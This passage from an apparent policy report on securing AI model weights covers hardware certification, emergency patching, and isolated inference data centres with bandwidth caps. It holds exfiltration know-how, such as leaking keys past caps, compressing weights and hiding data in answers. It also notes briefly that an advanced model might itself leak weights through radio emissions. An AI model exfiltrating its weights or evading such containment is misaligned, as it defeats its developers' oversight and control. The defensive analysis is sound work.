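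Composite evaluation saves work by reusing a certified part, but it also spreads that part's flaws. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced which certificates refer to which others. About 62% of smart-card products, but under 3% of other products, reused something from another certified product. In November 2023, the ten most widely used parts affected 23% of all valid smart-card certificates. The researchers also checked 245 references to heavily used parts by hand. In 69% of them, the newer product contained the whole part, so a critical flaw in the part would probably spread to the product.

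ROCA had already spread in this way, reaching the YubiKey 4 through the device's Infineon chip. But Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017) explains that the device's other functions, including logins with a different type of key, were unaffected.

Estonia had more trouble. In June 2017, a warning from an affected Austrian provider went to all EU members. It named two vulnerable products but not the chip's maker. Estonia's identity cards used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library, and the government learned that they were affected only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. A list of affected products was not enough because officials needed to know which library each card contained.

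An AI company should therefore keep a record of the library and firmware versions inside every certified part. This would matter more for accelerators than for cards, because a few accelerator designs hold the weights of many companies' models. If certification missed a flaw in one of these designs, every customer who relied on that design would be exposed.

### What certification does prevent

Evaluation also leads to fixes that customers never hear about, two or three per product by an old NIAP estimate. A flaw corrected before sale doesn't enter a vulnerability database, so no count of published vulnerabilities can measure this benefit.

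A certificate also claims resistance only up to a stated attack potential, and EUCLEAK may exceed it. Under the general scoring method, the attack might receive 19 points for more than six months of work, 6 for an expert, 4 for specialised equipment and 1 for easy access to the device. The total of 30 is above the 24 points that AVA_VAN.5 covers, but this is only a rough illustration because smart-card evaluators use an adapted scale. Even an attack above the limit wouldn't fully excuse the evaluators, since BSI required updated software before it would certify the affected TPMs again.

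Certification schemes can also organise the response to a flaw. Roche told Infineon, BSI and the French certification authority about EUCLEAK in April 2024, and Infineon had tested a patch by 26 July. The three new TPM certificates followed later that year. But not every product can be updated. BSI told heise online that some may need risk management instead, which can mean replacing them or accepting the risk. Even a prompt patch would not protect weights that an attacker had already copied.

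### Updating a certified product

Under the Common Criteria, "assurance continuity" lets a vendor change a certified product without repeating the whole evaluation. The vendor describes the changes and their effects in an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. A major change needs a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse its results for the unchanged parts.

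Maintenance does not include a new search for attacks, so the vulnerability analysis dates from the last evaluation. Buyers see little of the reasoning because impact analysis reports are confidential. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products with vulnerabilities found after certification. One vendor left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the certificate was issued. In several other cases, the vendor argued that the flaw was outside the evaluated boundary.

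Certificates normally last five years, but an analysis of known attacks can become outdated sooner. German and Dutch rules therefore call for a fresh assessment every 18 months when a certified part supports another product. *Chain of trust* found that about 23% of German smart-card references to such parts broke this rule, against 1% of Dutch ones, though some reassessments may not have been published. Large chip makers, at least, can renew certificates frequently. A report by BSI (2025) is the eighth version in a series of Infineon chip certificates that began in 2019.

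EUCC, the EU's certification scheme, has rules for patches. The vendor can have its patching process evaluated along with the product. It can then release a patch under that process in three situations:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated boundary, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate.
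- If it fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security, the vendor can deploy it at once while the laboratory carries out the necessary re-evaluation.

The last rule removes the worst conflict between security and certification, but customers still run code that the laboratory has not finished examining. The law also reserves certification at EUCC's "high" level for national authorities, as BSI explains, so a few public bodies would have to process the updates.

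The smart-card industry is also making updates part of the evaluated product. According to *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), by the trade association Eurosmart, the revised protection profile for security chips has an optional package for loading data securely, even in uncontrolled environments, and the next version is to include requirements from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Act, makers must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. A similar profile for accelerators, which neither version is meant for, could require a tested way to install patches.

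### One accelerator and one evaluation

The H100 shows how quickly an evaluation can fall behind. The last column of the table is hypothetical and assumes that Nvidia began preparing for a Common Criteria evaluation when the chip reached customers, then spent six months on the documents and two years with the laboratory.

| Date | What happened to the H100 and its successor | Hypothetical evaluation |
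|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 | – |
| October 2022 | The first servers with H100s ship | Nvidia starts preparing documents |
| April 2023 | – | The laboratory starts work |
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces Blackwell | The laboratory is almost halfway through |
| April 2024 | Nvidia releases the H100's confidential computing for general use | The security target may need to change |
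| April 2025 | Customers are already using Blackwell | The certification body issues a certificate |
| July 2026 | The H100 gets its FIPS validation at about this time | The certificate is 15 months old |
| October 2026 | – | A reassessment is due under an 18-month rule |
| April 2030 | – | The certificate expires |

Confidential computing would have been especially hard to cover. It is the feature an AI company most needs a laboratory to test, but it became generally available a year into the evaluation, so Nvidia would have had to either include an unfinished version from the start or extend the evaluation.

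Updates would have caused a similar problem. If the maker released one security update a quarter, it would release eight during the laboratory's evaluation and another 20 before the certificate expired. Serving software, which turns incoming prompts into work for the accelerators, may change every week.

Starting earlier would help. If Nvidia had begun the documents in April 2021, the same schedule would have produced a certificate in October 2023, a year after the first servers shipped but five months before Nvidia announced Blackwell. The certificate could then have been useful for several years, since companies keep running older accelerators after a new generation arrives. But Nvidia would have had to let the laboratory examine a design that was still changing, and to freeze its main security functions early.

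### When the certified version needs an urgent patch

An AI company can use attestation to check that its machines run the certified version. To make this possible, either the certification report or a signed list from the vendor would have to include the fingerprint of each piece of evaluated firmware and software. The company would then use these fingerprints as its key manager's list of approved versions.

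A flaw like TPM-Fail could let an attacker extract the attestation chip's signing key and forge attestations, so the chip needs to be patched as promptly as the accelerator.

Suppose the company's key manager accepts only certified version 1, and someone finds a serious flaw in that version. The maker releases version 2 the next day, but the laboratory needs months to examine it. If the company keeps accepting only version 1, an attacker can use the known flaw. If it accepts version 2, its machines are running code that no laboratory has checked. It could also stop serving the model, but few companies can afford to leave a large data centre idle for months.

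Installing version 2 is usually the least bad choice, because a flaw the attacker already knows about is more dangerous than one the patch might have introduced. The company could add the new fingerprint to the list with an expiry date that allows time for the re-evaluation. It should remove version 1's fingerprint from the list as soon as the company's machines have moved to version 2, to prevent the "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

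An emergency procedure also creates a risk, because anyone who can add a fingerprint to the list can approve a program that copies the weights. A state might invent an emergency, or exploit a real one, to get such a program approved. The two-person rule suggested earlier for key-manager policies would make this harder, especially if one of the two people worked outside the team that installs the patch.

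A small trusted core, like Amazon's isolation engine, would also make emergencies rarer. Engineers could update the serving software freely, as long as the core seldom changed and prevented that software from exporting weights. Current accelerators do not separate their functions this cleanly.

### AI and the difficulty of an attack

Attack-potential scores assume that people do the work of an attack. Time and expertise account for up to 27 of the 57 possible points, and AI systems are reducing the need for both, at least in software. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Firefox is one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs, so this is good evidence that AI can find flaws that years of human testing have missed.

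The result is weaker evidence about complete attacks. The model had the source code but turned only two of the flaws into working attacks, and those ran in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. No human team did the same job under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show exactly how much time AI saves. Anthropic sells the model and so has a commercial interest in the result, but Mozilla confirmed the flaws.

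Even a moderate reduction in the effort an attack takes could change what a certificate means. The table gives two scores for a hypothetical attack on a server's firmware, one for specialists working without AI and one for a single proficient person using a capable model.

| Factor | Specialists without AI | Proficient person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 (more than six months) | 4 (up to a month) |
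| Expertise | 8 (experts in several fields) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 32 | 12 |

At 32 points, a product with this flaw could pass AVA_VAN.5. At 12, it would fail even AVA_VAN.3, although nobody had changed the product.

AI makes less difference to the other three factors. An attacker still needs a probe and a few minutes with the device to carry out EUCLEAK. But Roche spent much of his time working out Infineon's algorithm from the signals, with several failed attempts, and an AI system might shorten that kind of work. Publication also makes an attack easier to repeat, because the next attacker doesn't have to discover the method. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a request to reproduce EUCLEAK that the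 security company NCC Group received in late 2024.

Laboratories can use the same AI tools, and they have the source code, which most attackers lack. A state may have stolen the code, but the vendor can still search first and fix what it finds before release. The search would be cheap enough to repeat whenever a more capable model appeared, instead of waiting 18 months for the next reassessment. The certification body could publish the date of the latest search and the AI systems used, so that an AI company would know whether a product with a five-year certificate was last tested against last month's attacks or those of 2023.

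## Does the scarcity of evaluated parts prevent certification?

Smart-card chips and data diodes have passed tests that imitate strong attackers, but no accelerator is publicly known to have done so. That suggests a simple argument against certifying any machine that serves weights:

1. No platform can earn a higher certificate than the parts it has to trust.
2. A platform that serves weights has to trust its accelerators, because they hold the weights in readable form.
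3. No accelerator has a high-level certificate.

Each premise has exceptions. Without them, no such platform could earn a high-level certificate today, however much its owner spent. A designer who makes full use of the exceptions ends up with a very different machine from the rented server described earlier.

### What the composition rules allow

The claim about trusted parts is common sense. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter by elsiejang1, applies it to companies that run models on several makers' chips, whose weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. Anthropic uses accelerators from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and Google's did not yet support confidential computing when the newsletter appeared.

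The Common Criteria apply much the same principle to composite evaluation by requiring that the reused part has had an evaluation at least as deep as the one claimed for the whole product. But composite evaluation is only a way to save work. A laboratory can also examine an uncertified accelerator as part of the server, as long as the maker supplies its design documents and source code. The vendor then spends more time and money than it would with a certified part, but a maker's refusal to supply the evidence is a much bigger obstacle.

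The vendor can also leave the accelerator outside the evaluation boundary and assume that it works. Nvidia's hypervisor for cars earned its EAL4+ certificate without an evaluation of the chip underneath, and operating system vendors often treat the processor the same way. A product can therefore hold a higher certificate than the hardware it runs on. This does little for an AI company that wants a laboratory to test whether the accelerator protects the weights.

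### Two layers of ordinary products

The American government has another way to make a system more secure than any of its parts alone. Under Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), agencies protect classified data with two independent layers of commercial encryption. NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the designs, called capability packages. One package connects two sites through one encrypted tunnel inside another, so an attacker who breaks the outer tunnel finds only more encrypted data. Another package encrypts the files on a laptop or phone twice.

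Every product needs a Common Criteria evaluation against a NIAP-approved profile, and most of those profiles require resistance only to a Basic attacker. Agencies can still use pairs of these products for data classified up to Top Secret. NIAP evaluations can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180, which helps explain the NSA's claim that agencies can put such systems into service "in months, not years".

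The NSA provides the assurance for the combination by designing the packages, assessing their risks and testing them. One of its senior officials accepts the inherent risk of each design, and an official at the agency using the design is responsible for building it as specified. An AI company could copy the two layers, but it would have no equivalent body to examine its design and share responsibility for the risk. The NSA still uses its own Type 1 equipment where it considers that better.

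Layering works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of finding a usable flaw in each product within a year. If the flaws are unrelated, its chance of breaking both is 9%. If both products use the same faulty library, one discovery may defeat both, and the chance stays close to 30%. The NSA therefore wants products from different manufacturers, or proof from a single manufacturer that the two products have significantly different code. Even then, a state can assign a team to each product at the same time, so the second layer may add more to the attack's cost than to its duration.

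An AI company could use this approach for stored weights and weights in transit, but the published packages do not cover data in use. Both layers of encryption must be removed before the model can run.

Two accelerators can't protect the same weights in series the way two encryptors can protect the same traffic. A company could split a model evenly between two makers' chips, so that a flaw in either design exposed only half the weights, but it would have to make the two kinds of chip work together at high speed. Running complete copies on several makes of chip increases the risk, because a flaw in any one of them can expose the whole model.

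### Designs that distrust the accelerator

Confidential computing makes the accelerator more important. In the design NVIDIA describes for confidential containers (packaged programs that run inside protected hardware), even the cloud provider is untrusted, so security depends on the hardware.

A designer can instead assume that an attacker already controls the accelerator, and build barriers around it that the weights can't cross. The trusted computing base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, depends on the claim. It includes the accelerator if the claim is "the host cannot read the accelerator's memory". If the claim is "no more than 10 kilobytes a second can leave this room over the network", the base is the outgoing link and whatever prevents anyone from adding another, so a faulty accelerator can't make the claim false.

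*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this approach for a different purpose. The goal is to let countries or companies that distrust one another check what a data centre is computing. Its proposal combines air gaps, physical monitoring and memory wiping with recomputation, in which several trusted machines of different designs repeat a random sample of the work.

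Recomputation could also help catch an accelerator that hides pieces of the weights in its answers, because a correctly working accelerator would give a different answer to the same prompt. If the checkers recompute 1% of all answers, an attacker who alters 500 of them has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. But a decryption key is short enough to hide in one answer, which would escape the check 99% of the time.

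The method also requires the computation to be exactly repeatable. A single component whose results vary slightly from run to run produces false alarms, and an update to any library can introduce such variation. The checking machines also need the weights, so they must be behind the same barriers.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes the most ambitious containment design, in which purpose-built SL5 facilities run models after training. Designers would divide each facility into strictly separated partitions, use data diodes to make traffic flow one way, and formally verify the protocols the partitions use to exchange information. The design is meant to protect the algorithms and users' data as well as the weights.

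The three measures support one another. Suppose prompts enter through one diode and answers leave through another. The partition that reads incoming prompts is the most exposed, since an attacker can send it anything. If an attacker takes it over, the partitioning still keeps the weights out of reach. The attacker must then find a flaw in the protocol to get further in, and the proof is meant to rule out such flaws. A practical drawback of diodes is that the receiver can't request a lost message again, so the sender has to include enough extra data for the receiver to repair errors.

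RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facilities unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reaches similar decisions about how to protect an AI data centre from attack by a state. Comer works at RAND. The last column of the table shows what each decision would probably cost the owner.

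| Topic | Decision | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Immediate answers at any hour |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Frequent updates and remote maintenance |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Standard servers |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Quick repairs and upgrades |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Technicians close to the machines |

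Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside". This is also a reason to doubt the value of certifying an ordinary AI server, since a testing laboratory would examine many features that a safer machine would lack.

RAND says that such facilities can be built today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, RAND (2024) had said that some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because such a facility only runs finished models on fixed software, while a frontier company also trains new models, changes its code constantly and serves the public.

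The word "proven" fits the technologies better than the facility. Diodes have high-level certificates, and engineers have formally verified small kernels and protocols. But RAND also tells interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, and calls for purpose-built features developed from concept to circuit. Somebody still has to make those components, assemble them and show that the whole system resists attack. The claim is therefore good evidence that work can start without a certified accelerator, but weaker evidence that a finished facility would reach SL5.

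### How slowly can the answers leave?

A containment design for weights depends on a cap on outgoing data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware to limit the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave, and the limit must hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft. The SL5 task force has not chosen a figure and wants each organisation to set the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

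Copying out one terabyte, or about 500 billion weights, takes 11.6 days at one megabyte a second (MB/s) and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes a second (kB/s), by which time the model would probably be long out of date.

Text needs little bandwidth. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and each token takes about four bytes, one answer needs about 200 bytes a second. The table shows what happens as more people use the model at once, assuming that the bandwidth cap equals the rate the service needs and that the thief can use all of that bandwidth.

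| Answers being written at once | Outgoing text | Time to steal one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 kB/s | 3.2 years |
| 5,000 | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| 500,000 | 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours |

A cap of 10 kB/s could suit a small government office or research team. A busy public service would need a cap so high that it would give almost no protection. Splitting the service among a hundred enclaves, each with its own cap, helps only if the attacker can't take over many of them, because each enclave holds a full copy of the weights and could leak a different hundredth of it.

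This matters less for the SL5 standard than for a public chatbot, because the network the standard describes has no outside connections and is used mainly for AI research inside the company. The task force also suggests ways to use less of the allowance, such as processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's private reasoning before an answer leaves. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, removing the reasoning cuts the traffic by 90%. Ordinary text compression would reduce it further.

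Monitoring makes a given cap more effective. A thief who uses a busy service's whole allowance leaves none for answers to users, who will complain within minutes. If the thief can divert only 1% of a 1 MB/s link without anyone noticing, the theft takes 3.2 years again. Unlike an estimate based on the cap alone, this one depends on how good the monitoring is, and hidden data can look much like ordinary text.

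A thief can also compress the weights, as developers often do by reducing them from 16 bits each to four, which loses some quality. This shrinks one terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which would take about nine and a half months to steal at 10 kB/s, or under three days at 1 MB/s. An owner should therefore set the cap by the smallest version of the model still worth stealing.

The device that enforces the cap could be very simple. A diode whose transmitter physically can't send faster than 10 kB/s needs no software to enforce the limit, and laboratories have already tested ordinary diodes at AVA_VAN.5. A vendor could seek a high-level certificate for this narrow claim without needing anything from the accelerator's maker.

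### What a cap does not stop

A bandwidth cap protects only data that is too large to send out quickly. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes and crosses a 10 kB/s link in about three milliseconds. In the inference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage, so a state that has already copied those files needs only the key to decrypt them. The owner therefore has to put the encrypted files behind the cap as well, or use a key manager that never exports the key.

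Research secrets are small too. A megabyte of plain text can hold several hundred pages of notes on how to train a better model, and it can be sent out in 100 seconds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, treats such knowledge as something to protect in its own right.

A state could also train an imitation of the model on its answers. At 10 kB/s, about 216 million tokens leave each day, or nearly 80 billion a year. The answers would usually go to many people, but a state that collected a good share of them would have a large training set. According to RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to do this.

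Insiders may not need the network, because someone has to carry the encrypted disks that the SL5 task force allows for transfers above the cap.

An attacker could also send data without using the network cable, for example by varying a machine's radio emissions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* raises the possibility that an advanced model might do this itself. It calls for shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

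A limit on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage, because sabotage requires data to go in. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists sabotage alongside intellectual property theft among the immediate and serious risks of doing nothing. An attacker who controlled the accelerator could make the model give wrong answers in chosen cases. If the owner's security claim includes correct answers, the accelerator must again be part of the trusted computing base unless other machines repeat its work.

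### Is the part missing, or the evidence?

Public records show no accelerator with a high-level certificate. But makers ship large numbers of accelerators with confidential computing, and a laboratory could start examining one as soon as its maker handed over the documents and source code. These chips may already be secure enough against an attacker who controls only the software, and may lack only the evidence to show it, but nobody outside the maker can tell.

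Closed designs are the most direct cause of the scarcity, since an individual buyer has little power to demand disclosure. But secret designs can still be evaluated. Evaluation laboratories sign confidentiality agreements, and smart-card makers get their products evaluated while guarding their designs at least as closely.

Weak demand probably explains more. CSfC shows that manufacturers will have their products evaluated when an important buyer requires it. US policy allows only products on the NSA's list of approved components to protect classified data under the programme. To join the list, a manufacturer must build to a NIAP-approved profile, pass an evaluation and sign an agreement with the NSA. Enough manufacturers do this that the NSA updates the list every two or three weeks.

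No comparable rule applies to accelerators that hold frontier weights, and the newest framework may not create much pressure for one. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, aimed at 31 of the more feasible kinds of attack. Companies are supposed to be able to introduce these controls within 6 to 12 months, but an EAL4 evaluation of an accelerator could easily take longer. Since SL3 is also meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, few companies will need such an evaluation to reach it.

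Suitable profiles and experienced laboratories are also lacking. Only the American scheme strictly requires a profile, but under EUCC an approved one would allow the strictest vulnerability analysis. A group of chip makers, AI companies and laboratories could write one for accelerators, as a similar group did for dedicated security components. Laboratories would then have a reason to train people in AI hardware. If the group followed NIAP's usual approach, evaluations would be quick, but they would test resistance only to a Basic attacker.

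All these obstacles are commercial and organisational, and a few large buyers acting together could remove most of them over several years. But certifying today's commercial accelerators would not be enough against an attacker with physical access, because they lack the tamper protection that the SL5 task force wants. Accelerators with that protection are scarce, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question whether suitable ones will be available in time.

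The scarcity of evaluated parts therefore prevents a strong certificate for a general-purpose server whose security claim depends on the accelerator, but not for a facility's outgoing link or a key manager. An owner who relies on those narrower certificates has to accept a slower, more isolated service.

### Can any certificate cover a top-priority operation?

Some people with experience of security assurance think the supply of parts is irrelevant. Like the most pessimistic of RAND's experts, they doubt that anyone can withstand a state's top-priority operation, at least for two years and while the weights are in use.

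A certificate shows that a product enforces a policy, but even perfect enforcement won't stop an attacker who takes a route the policy omits. Intelligence services also have decades of experience with methods their targets have never heard of, and an evaluation laboratory can't score an attack that none of its staff can imagine.

One strong part may add little security on its own, as a rough calculation shows. RAND estimated that the most capable states have a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software and hardware that run a model. The other figures here are invented. Suppose an evaluation, followed by repairs, reduces that chance to 20%. If the state also has three unrelated routes, such as a bribed employee, a tampered delivery and a stolen administrator's account, each with a 50% chance of success, its chance of succeeding by at least one route falls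 only from 97.5% to 90%. If the owner also cuts each of the other routes to 10%, it falls to about 42%. A certificate therefore helps an owner much more if they have already dealt with guards, staff and suppliers.

Sceptics also predict that companies will not adopt the measures that might work. Isolation is the most important of these measures and the hardest to adopt, because customers want immediate answers and engineers want to change the software every week. A company may therefore substitute a weaker measure and call it equivalent. Outside evaluation helps detect this, because a laboratory can check whether an outgoing link is limited to 10 kB/s or whether someone has added a faster one for convenience.

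The sceptics are probably right that no certificate can justify the claim that a platform is secure against state attackers, and the Common Criteria do not provide for that claim. But in routine operations, a state may choose another target or method if the cheap attacks are blocked. Against the few operations where cost hardly matters, the owner's safest option may be to keep the most dangerous weights on as few machines as possible and delete unneeded copies.
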